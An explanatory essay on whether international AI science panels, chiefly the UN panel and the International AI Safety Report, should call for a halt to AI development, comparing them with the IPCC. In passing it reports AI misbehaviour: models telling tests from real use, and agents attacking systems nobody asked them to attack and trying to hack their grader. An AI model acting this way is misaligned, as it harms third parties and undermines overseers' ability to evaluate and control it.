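# Should international scientific panels on AI call for a halt to development?

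## The two AI panels and the rule against prescribing policy

International scientific panels review the research on problems that cross borders and tell governments what researchers have established and where they still disagree. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two such panels. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which was first published in full in January 2025. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

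Both panels follow a rule associated with the IPCC that an assessment should be relevant to policy but should not tell governments which policy to adopt. The panels' own findings have made this non-prescription rule somewhat harder to defend. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It added that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader might fairly ask why forty experts who agreed on this did not also call for a halt to development.

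There are roughly three views on whether international scientific panels on AI should call for a halt to development. The first is that panels should report the evidence and leave any halt to governments. The second is that panels should call for a halt themselves once the evidence warrants it. The third falls between these: governments would set the conditions for a halt in advance, and scientists would report when those conditions are met. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of who writes the panels' reports, who can change the text, and what the mandates allow.

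### The International AI Safety Report

Governments left the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, wanting an evidence base on general-purpose AI. This term covers models and systems that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots, rather than a single job such as reading mammograms. The most capable of these systems at any given time are called frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the resulting report.

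Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 people wrote it, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

Governments only advise on the Safety Report. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 edition lists China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union among the nominators, but not the United States. Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers take up comments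 "where appropriate". Nobody outside the writing team votes on the text, and the Chair "has ultimate responsibility for it".

Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the Chair also decides who writes the report, with advice from the Secretariat. The Secretariat convenes the advisory panel, collates its comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. This arrangement gives one person considerable authority and one government much of the administrative work. It is also quick by the standards of international assessments, because no delegation has to agree to the report before it comes out.

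In their account of the Safety Report's independence, Bengio and colleagues write that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". In the list of contributors, they add that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". The word "specific" probably leaves room for general advice, such as that governments need better ways of measuring AI risk, but it is hard to see how the rule would allow a sentence telling companies to stop training a class of model.

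The Safety Report instead offers policymakers help with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that turn out not to work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel adopted the term, citing the Safety Report.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

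The UN panel is more formal. Governments agreed to create it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the UN General Assembly set out the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not join. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and must continue to do so if appointed.

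An open call brought in over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, as the resolution requires: Bengio again, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

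The same man chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, which the UN panel's own report cites. Agreement between the two bodies therefore doesn't amount to two independent readings of the evidence. The overlap isn't improper, and it may be unavoidable in a field with a limited number of senior people.

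The Assembly asked the panel for one annual summary report, together with "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". A thematic brief is a short report on a single pressing issue, and the panel can choose the issue and the timing. The briefs so far include one from September 2026 on the loss of human control over AI agents (AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision). Another, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The July 2026 report was preliminary. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the panel's launch announcement (2026), and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives the occasion as a meeting in New York that May.

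Nobody outside the panel approves what it publishes. The UN does not review the findings, and the secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates, does not direct the scientific work. The panel works by "broad consensus", which means that members affirm that they agree with the findings on the whole but do not have to endorse every point. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, Ressa said at the launch that forty scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A body that works this way will tend to say less than many of its members believe, which matters for any discussion of halts.

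Outsiders have still questioned the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the July report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Funding is one obvious thing to examine. The Assembly gave the panel a secretariat "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that they are public.

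Two limits in the resolution are directly relevant to halts. The first is that the panel may deal only with the non-military domain. The panel has read this strictly, and excludes even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that it concerns the military. Any call by the panel for a halt could therefore cover only civilian development, and not a government's military programme, even if that programme used much the same models.

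The second limit is the non-prescription rule. The Assembly describes the annual report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the front of the July report, the panel's members use the phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" and describe their mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The UN responds to suspicions that the panel wants to slow innovation by saying that the panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

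The Assembly's resolution also set up a separate forum for policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, academics and civil society meet there for up to two days a year, and the panel presents its annual report. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. At the launch a few days earlier, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, given that the US government had just withdrawn and then reinstated two of them. Bengio replied that "our role is not to make recommendations". Ressa admitted that this might sound like a cop-out, and said that the prescribing would happen the following week in Geneva.

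The UN General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue the job of holding discussions, sharing practices and producing a co-chairs' summary. In 2027 the co-chairs are also to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The UN states that the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The panel therefore hands its findings to a forum that can discuss a halt but cannot order one. Any halt would have to come from national governments, a new treaty or the companies.

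The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, in 2027. The panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could ask it to say more about halts, or narrow its mandate if they thought it had said too much.

### Where the rule comes from

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published climate research and does none of its own. Each assessment cycle produces three large reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways of limiting climate change), followed by a shorter synthesis. The first cycle took two years, and the five since then have each taken between five and nine.

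De Pryck and Hulme (2022) explain in *Reports* that governments are involved in an IPCC report from beginning to end. Member governments first approve the outline at a plenary meeting. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected bureau selects among them. Experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Governments comment again on the Summary for Policymakers, which condenses a report that can run to 1,500 pages into around 30. At a final plenary, delegates go through the summary line by line, and the governments and the scientists who wrote the report must agree on each line.

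The IPCC uses three terms for how closely governments scrutinize its reports. Governments "approve" the summary line by line. They "accept" the long underlying report, meaning they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not argued over each sentence. They "adopt" the longer synthesis report section by section. A minister who quotes the summary is therefore using words that the minister's own government has agreed to.

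This procedure comes with a rule that the IPCC should be "neutral, policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", in IPCC wording quoted by De Pryck and Hulme. In the IPCC's first cycle, however, one working group had to assess possible response strategies, which came close to giving advice. In 1991 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate what became the UN climate convention, and the policy work moved there. The political scientist Tora Skodvin, whom De Pryck and Hulme cite, argues that the new committee allowed the IPCC to withdraw from its explicit advisory function. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue copy this separation of scientific assessment from negotiation, except that the Dialogue does not yet negotiate anything.

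An episode from the 2010s shows how the rule works when the science comes close to a political decision. The climate convention commits its parties to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and in 2014 the IPCC's plenary argued at length over whether a summary should include a box on that provision. They left it out, saying the evidence was not robust enough. A year later governments wrote an aspiration to limit warming to 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC to report on it. The request surprised the scientists, and the IPCC had to appeal to researchers for new studies. The resulting report, in 2018, assessed what 1.5 °C of warming would mean and which pathways could hold it there, after governments had already chosen to aim for that limit.

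The rule has since travelled well beyond climate. The United Nations University (2025), comparing the AI panel with earlier bodies, advises all such mechanisms to "avoid prescriptive policymaking" while keeping their output directly usable for decisions. The three bodies nonetheless differ in who stands behind the text:

| Body | Who appoints | Who approves the text | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
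| Safety Report | The Chair chooses the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The writing team, under a Chair with final responsibility | No "specific policy recommendations" |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Nothing prescriptive; it may review options |
| IPCC | Its bureau, from nominees of governments and observer organisations | Governments, line by line for the summary | Nothing prescriptive; it may assess options and their effects |

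Both AI panels adopted the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy but not the procedure that enforces it. At the IPCC, if a draft told governments what to do, their delegates could object before it was published. At the AI panels, the only safeguard before publication is the restraint of the members or the Chair. Either panel could publish a call for a halt, and no government could strike it out. This freedom also means that no government has endorsed the panels' findings, so every government remains free to dismiss them.

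### Five kinds of statement

People may use "calling for a pause" to describe several different things a panel might do. The five below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each builds on the same sentence from the UN panel's July 2026 report.

A finding states what the evidence shows and how uncertain it is. For example, the UN panel writes in its executive summary, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." In the governance chapter, it puts this more softly, writing that such methods "remain underdeveloped". A reader would take the first wording to mean that nothing works, and the second to mean that some methods work but not well enough. Anyone who wanted to base a case for a halt on this finding would need to know which the panel meant.

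When a panel issues a warning, it adds where the facts may lead and treats that outcome as bad, but it doesn't ask anyone to act. Using the same finding, it could warn that people may lose control of AI systems as the systems grow more capable, because these methods are lacking. That warning already includes the value judgement that losing control is bad, but hardly anyone would disagree.

A pause condition is an observable situation that people specify in advance as a reason to halt AI development. A hypothetical condition might say that if developers have a system that can work unsupervised for a month, and independent testers cannot show that its operators can stop it, nobody should train a more capable one. The finding does not determine the numbers in such a condition. Choosing a month rather than a week, or how often the operators must succeed, means deciding how much risk to accept.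 But people can agree on a pause condition before anything has gone wrong and while no company stands to lose by it. Once it is in place, reporting that it has been met looks like an ordinary finding again.

A call to halt is a panel's collective statement that some AI development should stop now. In the example, the panel would say that because reliable methods of control are lacking, developers should stop training more autonomous systems until such methods exist. This goes well beyond the finding. It implies that the danger is already great enough to justify stopping, that stopping would work better than closer monitoring or a slower release, and that it is worth giving up the benefits for a time, in medicine for instance. Such a call has no legal force. A co-chair who says the same thing in an interview is giving a personal opinion, even if it is widely reported.

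The strongest statement a panel could make is a binding declaration, which would call for a halt and have legal consequences. Governments would have agreed beforehand, by treaty or in national law, that training above some level of autonomy must stop if the panel declares that reliable control is lacking. The declaration would then work rather like a court order. Neither AI panel has any such power, and the Global Dialogue could not confer it.

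As both panels interpret the rule against prescribing policy, they can issue findings and warnings but cannot call for a halt, let alone make a binding declaration. A pause condition, which sets a threshold for halting development, is harder to classify. If a panel chose the threshold and said that a halt should follow once it was crossed, it would be prescribing policy, even if the halt came later. If governments chose the threshold and the panel only reported on it, the panel could argue that it had stayed within its mandate, much as the IPCC did when it assessed a temperature limit that governments had chosen.

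So far the UN panel has issued findings and warnings. Its "central warning" is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It gave a more pointed warning in its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which reviewed options "rather than issuing recommendations". The Safety Report consists mostly of findings, and its warnings are milder. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that AI models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and conclude that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Neither panel has set a pause condition, called for a halt or declared anything binding.

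Companies have come closer to setting conditions for a pause than the panels have. According to the Safety Report, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as they build more capable models. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds, which the developers set internally. Both panels report these practices without setting conditions of their own.

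People around the UN panel have also gone further than its text. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", then left the room to the co-chairs, saying he did so out of respect for the panel's independence. In that day's press release, Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high". That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which a finding leaves out, and it appeared under her own name.

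The panel's collective text also contains what most readers would call a recommendation. In its chapter on human rights and democracy, the July report names the "most urgent governance shift required", a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. This has nothing to do with halting AI development, but the panel's forty members let it through despite their non-prescriptive mandate, and no government had the chance to remove it.

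## The case for reporting evidence and leaving halts to governments

The UN panel's co-chairs explained why it does not recommend policies when they presented its preliminary report to journalists on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio said that if the panel made policy recommendations, "our work would become very politicized", and that this would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report avoids prescribing "by design", which makes it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

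Bengio had told governments much the same on 19 June, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The European Union's delegate asked how the panel would convey an "imperative" if its findings clearly pointed to a needed response. Bengio said the panel had kept the limits of its mandate in mind throughout, which didn't quite answer the question. He addressed it more directly later in the session, saying that scientists can tell governments what is at stake in each risk, and governments can then decide under uncertainty, as they do elsewhere in risk management. On this view, alarmed scientists should say how likely and how bad an outcome is, and leave the response to governments.

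At the July press conference, a journalist from the news agency AFP said that the IPCC had also concentrated on describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, "and it didn't work". She said many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change and told governments what to do (some IPCC authors now want the panel itself to prescribe policy). She asked whether the AI panel shouldn't at least be able to say that a certain direction could mean the end of humanity.

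Bengio replied that the UN had given the political job to the Global Dialogue, and that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, take part in policy debates outside the panel. He also argued on philosophical grounds that "there's truth and there's preferences", and "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". People who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep the two separate.

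This explains why the panel stays out of policy, but it doesn't answer the journalist's account of the history. Bengio could have pointed out that governments had the IPCC's descriptions when they negotiated a climate convention and the Paris Agreement, and that nobody can observe what a more prescriptive IPCC would have achieved. The climate case shows that describing a danger well may not be enough to make governments act, but not that a recommendation from the same scientists would have been enough.

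### Keeping wishes out of the evidence

Spelled out, Bengio's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evidence can settle what is true, but it cannot settle what people should want.
2. A call to halt combines a claim about danger with a preference about how much danger to accept.
3. When one body issues both, the preference distorts the facts, or readers come to believe that it has.
4. A scientific panel is of little use once people distrust its facts.
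5. A panel should therefore not call for a halt.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which covers two mechanisms. First, readers may discount findings that seem to serve a cause, which researchers can test with survey experiments. Second, taking a position can affect how a panel's members assess later evidence. Suppose a panel called for a halt in July, and in December had to assess a new method of controlling AI agents that seemed to work. Its members would have a public position to defend, whereas a panel that had not taken one could simply report the result.

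Bengio's example weakens this argument, because the IPCC also avoids prescribing policy and the wrangling happens anyway, since governments have to approve the summary. A background paper for an IPCC meeting on communication acknowledges that this exposes the text to "editing that adds ambiguity in the interests of diplomatic compromise", although scientists have the last word and the process otherwise tends to make the summary clearer. The IPCC's experience is a better reason to keep governments away from the text, as the UN panel already does, than to keep policy out of it.

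A defender can reply that governments fight over the summary because they expect others to quote it against them in negotiations. If so, the distortion comes from the policy stakes, not the approval meeting itself, and a panel of forty could have the same fight among its own members. Bengio told the General Assembly that no member can veto the report, but that any member who disagrees strongly enough can have the disagreement stated at the end. No member did so in July. A call to halt might well prompt the first such statements, although this is a guess, since the members have not faced the question.

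Leaving out recommendations doesn't make a text neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development referred to "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention human designers. Salvaggio considers this a political choice that hides the responsibility of the people who build the systems. He has a point, but the remedy would be a better definition, which the panel would need even if it called for a halt.

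### The honest broker

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, has given this position much of its vocabulary. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he distinguishes four roles for experts. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision maker. An issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. An honest broker sets out the options and leaves the choice to someone else, much as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go. *Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis's 2007 review of his book *The Honest Broker*, quotes his definition of this last role as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice".

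Pielke objects to advocates who pass their preferences off as science, not to advocacy itself. He also thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, because no single expert can see every option or escape their own biases.

By these definitions, a panel that called for a halt would be an issue advocate, though an open one. An honest broker would report the evidence, but it would also list a halt beside alternatives such as licensing or closer monitoring, and explain the drawbacks of each and who would bear them. Pielke (2004), in *Bring the Policy Back In*, criticised the IPCC for no longer evaluating a wide range of policy options after its first assessment, and argued that this left it more open to charges of bias. The same criticism would apply to an AI panel that said nothing about halts. Ressa told the July press conference that the panel gives "the evidence and the options",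 which sounds like an honest broker's role.

Someone still has to decide which options go on the list. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom to argue that all analysis serves some constituency, and that analysts do better to recognise whose interests they serve. Pielke's preference for committees partly answers this, because forty people from different regions are less likely than one person to overlook an option, though they may share the assumptions of their profession.

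Pielke believes the IPCC shows what happens when assessors become advocates. In *The Political Agenda of the IPCC*, he compares two of its assessments. In 2014, he writes, the IPCC used "transformation pathways" to mean alternative ways of cutting emissions, and stressed that there were many. In its sixth assessment, it wrote about reorganising whole social and economic systems, "inner transitions" in people's values, and economies that do not grow. He concludes that the IPCC must choose between assessment and advocacy, and that "there is no middle ground".

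Pielke offers the link between the IPCC's politics and its scientific errors as a hypothesis, and concedes that a reader could build a different political story from almost 10,000 pages. His verdict is more mixed in *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank where he is a senior fellow. He finds that the group on physical science has mostly "played things straight", while the group on impacts is "deeply politicized" and a narrow circle of modellers has captured the group on mitigation. Some of the papers he accuses the IPCC of ignoring are his own. He may be right about them, but he is a party to the dispute. His examples are also mostly about selective citation and framing, which could occur in a report that made no recommendations.

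Pielke's criticism causes a more immediate problem for the AI panels' leaders. In 2004 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, wrote a foreword to a report in which campaign groups demanded particular climate policies. Pielke thought this invited the charge that the IPCC had a hidden agenda, whatever its own reports contained. He doubted that a chair's personal views could be kept separate from the panel's work, but Bengio relies on that separation. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 Safety Report, he spoke as a researcher rather than as chair when he said that an international agreement on AI was in countries' "rational interest". Readers don't always make that distinction. Salvaggio, for example, traces the UN panel's definition of AI to Bengio's personal warnings about existential risk. Anyone who thinks a panel must avoid recommendations to protect its reputation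 should probably also want its chairs to say less in interviews, even though few others in the debate know as much.

### What rival governments will accept

Ressa's remark about Washington and Beijing rests on an argument about bargaining. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Companies in these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a halt that left out either country would let much of the most advanced development continue. The two governments would need to agree on the facts before they could negotiate a halt, but neither wants to accept a text that the other could use to demand a concession.

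A government can accept a panel's finding that reliable methods of controlling AI are lacking without conceding anything on policy, as long as the panel recommends nothing. If the panel also calls for a halt, accepting the finding weakens the government's case for continuing development. A government that doesn't want to stop then has a reason to attack the science.

The response to the panel's work gives this some support. The panel includes two Americans, two Chinese members and a Russian, none of whom asked to record a disagreement in July. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai welcomed the report as independent and "non-politicized", though a university institute does not speak for the Chinese government. At the June briefing, India's delegate urged the panel to avoid "policy prescription" and said that confidence in the process depended on preserving the balance that governments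 had negotiated.

Other governments at the same briefing wanted more. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Brazil's delegate also expected recommendations. Restraint has also not protected scientific panels from attack or rejection. Carbon Brief has reported on the US exit from the IPCC in January 2026 and a deadlock among governments over the timetable for the IPCC's next reports. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, attacked the UN panel over its links to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, even though the panel refuses to prescribe policy.

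Defenders of restraint reply that the developing countries were mostly asking to receive things, such as technology, finance and access to data, whereas a halt would require states to give something up. A panel that agreed to recommend technology transfer would also find it harder to refuse the next bloc's request. As for the attacks, defenders need only claim that calling for a halt would make matters worse. That is plausible but hard to test, because whenever a panel is rejected they can say that a bolder one would have suffered more.

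### Who may weigh the costs

A further argument concerns democratic legitimacy, and would hold even if a call to halt cost the panels no credibility at all:

1. A call to halt implies that the risk it would reduce outweighs the benefits people would lose.
2. The risks and benefits fall on different people, who value them differently.
3. Only people who answer to those affected have the right to make that trade for them.
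4. The members of a scientific panel do not answer to those affected.
5. They should therefore leave the choice to people who do.

The fourth premise follows from the panel's independence, because members whom no government or company can instruct also represent nobody. The second premise came up in June, when India's delegate asked the panel to give benefits equal attention, because developing countries hope to use AI to improve schools, health care and farming. A health minister in a country with too few doctors may reasonably accept a risk that a computer scientist in Montreal would not.

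The panel's members would also have to weigh things they say they cannot yet measure. In July they said they could not draw confident conclusions on some subjects, among them AI's effects on the wider economy and the effectiveness of governance instruments, which would include a halt.

Pielke's model draws on a similar view of democracy, which a review in American Scientist traces to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In this view, experts serve democracy by clarifying the choices open to decision makers. Pielke contrasts it with a view he associates with James Madison, in which scientists lobby like any other interest group. The reviewer suggests that "guided democracy" would be a better name for Schattschneider's view, which is a fair point because experts who define the choices also hold power.

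An obvious objection is that a panel that recommends a halt doesn't impose one, just as a doctor who recommends surgery doesn't override the patient. A panel's silence also probably doesn't leave the choice with the public. Ressa told journalists that restraint on the most powerful systems "depends on developer goodwill" because nobody outside the companies verifies their risk thresholds. Company executives have no democratic mandate to weigh the risks either.

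Pielke himself allows that an expert's role depends on context, and he contrasts advising people when a tornado is approaching with advising on national abortion policy. In a tornado everyone wants to survive, so a meteorologist who tells people to get to the basement takes no choice away from them. If losing control of AI is a danger of that kind, people's values hardly differ on whether to avoid it, and the second premise fails.

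But taking shelter takes a few minutes, while a halt could delay medical and scientific progress by years, and experts disagree about how close the danger is. Bengio told the press conference that AI's progress might level off or accelerate, and that he was "agnostic" about forecasts that AI could soon drive its own development. Given this uncertainty, people who all want to survive can still disagree about a halt. The legitimacy argument supports caution when the evidence is uncertain, but it gets weaker as the danger becomes clearer and nearer. It is a poor reason for scientists to keep quiet if they are confident that a disaster is imminent.

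People suspicious of members' interests would question what a panel doesn't recommend as well as what it does. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries on AI at the UN, notes that four of the panel's forty members work primarily for large US technology companies. If the panel could call for a halt and chose not to, critics could blame those four.

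### A forum for the decision

When the AFP journalist challenged him, Bengio's first answer was that the UN already has a place for politics. To agree on a halt, governments would need to settle who stops what, for how long, and how anyone would check. That takes negotiators who can commit their states and who answer for the result at home, which scientists serving in a personal capacity cannot do. And if the panel announced its preferred policy before the Global Dialogue met, delegates might spend their time arguing about the panel.

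Leaving halts to governments works only if the forum where they meet can act on the panel's evidence. The Dialogue cannot order a halt, and its first two sessions are ten months apart. The panel's July report cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems could complete tasks roughly three to six times as long by the second session.

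Governments don't have to wait for the Dialogue, however. The United States withdrew and reinstated two models without any recommendation from the UN panel. A call from the panel to halt development wouldn't give the Dialogue any new power. If it is too weak, governments can strengthen it when they review the arrangements in 2027. Until they do, the panel risks the problem Oweke describes, in which scientists keep their distance from governments to protect their credibility and governments find little use for the scientists' work.

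## The case for calling a halt when the evidence warrants it

The best-known demand to stop AI development is an open letter from March 2023, before either of the AI panels existed. Its signatories, including Bengio and Elon Musk, asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. The idea that an international panel should tell governments what to do has a longer history in climate science, where some of the people who write IPCC reports, and some who study them, have grown frustrated with the non-prescription rule. The critics below were writing about climate, so their arguments need some adapting to AI.

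### Dissent at the IPCC

In 2023 five IPCC lead authors argued that climate scientists should be able to prescribe policies and oversee how governments carry them out, according to Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies*, which drew on reporting by The Guardian. Sonia Seneviratne, an IPCC vice-chair, told the newspaper that as climate change worsens "it is becoming more difficult to be policy relevant without being prescriptive". She wanted to tell governments something fairly modest, that certain policies are necessary to reach an aim they have set.

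A statement of that kind is about how to achieve an aim, which scientists can settle with evidence, at least in principle. It doesn't include their own preferences. But they need an aim to start from, and the Paris Agreement gave climate scientists one. Governments agree that AI should be safe but not on how much risk to accept, so an AI panel that followed Seneviratne's example would also have to choose the aim.

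Gert-Jan Nabuurs, a coordinating lead author on three IPCC reports, complained that countries were exerting more and more influence and that the rule meant authors "can't make hard statements on what should be done". Only his complaint about the rule applies to the AI panels, because no government edits their text.

The sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist go further, arguing in their chapter in *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022) that the panel "needs to provide policy advice". In their view, the IPCC could once do its job by making governments aware of climate change, but since the Paris Agreement the task has been to transform whole societies. They think its 2018 report on 1.5 °C already came close to giving such advice. Many of the report's pathways relied on nuclear power and on ways of removing carbon dioxide that nobody had tested on a large scale, and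 readers could take this as support for those technologies. Lidskog and Sundqvist concede that few governments would welcome an international panel's verdict on their policies, and that researchers may handle value-laden questions badly.

Their argument applies to AI only if governments already accept the danger. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that in September 2026 President Trump called the premise that AI development needs slowing a "sick conspiracy". The panels' main task may still be to raise awareness of the danger.

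De Pryck argues in the Green European Journal that the IPCC's claim to neutrality helps maintain the status quo. She writes that its message stays harmless because it "deals in generalities that neither upset nor blame anyone". But her remedy is to bring campaigners, local authorities, indigenous communities and ordinary citizens into the discussion. She also traces the IPCC's authority to the space it gives governments for negotiation. A panel that announced a halt on its own would lose some of that authority.

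In the most drastic proposal, *The tragedy of climate change science* (2021), Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White called on scientists to stop producing IPCC assessments until governments act on the ones they have. Such a strike makes some sense when governments accept the science and ignore it, but a strike by an AI panel would leave governments with old evidence in a field where evidence goes out of date within months.

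The dissenters may be unusual. *Science for transformative change* (2024) reports interviews with 18 IPCC experts, who wanted their work to be useful to governments but stressed that it should not prescribe policy. Those 18 were among some 60 experts invited, and only three of them came from the Global South, so the interviews can't show how common either view is among the nearly 800 experts who worked on the IPCC's latest assessment.

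None of these critics asks a panel to demand that an industry stop work. Advocates of a halt have to add to the critics' case, and much of what they can add comes from the speed of AI development and the rivalry between AI companies.

### The cost of waiting

The Safety Report presents the evidence dilemma as a problem for policymakers, but it also challenges the view that a panel stays neutral by waiting. Companies go on training models while scientists gather evidence, so waiting amounts to a policy of letting development continue, which has consequences of its own.

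Suppose, for illustration, that a year's halt would do 1 unit of harm through delayed medicines and lost income, and that losing control of AI would do 100. If the halt were certain to prevent that loss of control, it would be justified whenever the chance of the loss was above 1%. If the halt reduced that chance by only a tenth, the chance would have to be above 10%. In both cases, a halt can be justified well short of proof. Someone who insists on near-certainty is treating a needless halt as about as harmful as losing control of AI.

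The ratio of 100 to 1 depends on what people value, so evidence alone cannot settle it. Researchers could in principle measure how much a halt would reduce the danger, but the UN panel itself says they cannot yet do so with confidence.

Waiting to call a halt has value if better evidence will arrive in time to use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this was true of AI until recently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

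Amodei changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. This is a forecast from someone who sells AI, but if he is roughly right, waiting for evidence is far more dangerous now than it was in 2023. He also openly acknowledges that going slowly can do harm, since his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

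The evidence dilemma is a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't show that the panel should be the one to act. As Bengio told the General Assembly, governments can make that decision. Anyone who wants the panel to call for a halt therefore needs some reason to think that governments will not conclude on their own that a halt is warranted.

### What experts owe the people at risk

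One reason for a panel to call for a halt is that officials may not know how to read its findings. An official could take the UN panel's finding on control methods as a list of research still to be done or as an emergency. If the experts think it is an emergency, they arguably have a duty to say so and to say what should be done. People expect an engineer who finds cracks in a bridge to say that it should close, and would blame her if she only recorded the measurements.

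A panel's silence about what to do can also mislead. A minister who hears forty experts describe a catastrophe and recommend nothing may conclude that they aren't very worried. The minister may not know that the panel's mandate keeps them from making recommendations.

The bridge comparison makes this argument look slightly stronger than it is, however. An engineer usually works to a code that sets how much load a damaged structure may carry, so when she says the bridge should close, she is reporting that it fails a standard other people chose. AI has no agreed code of that kind, so a panel that called for a halt would be both setting the standard and applying it.

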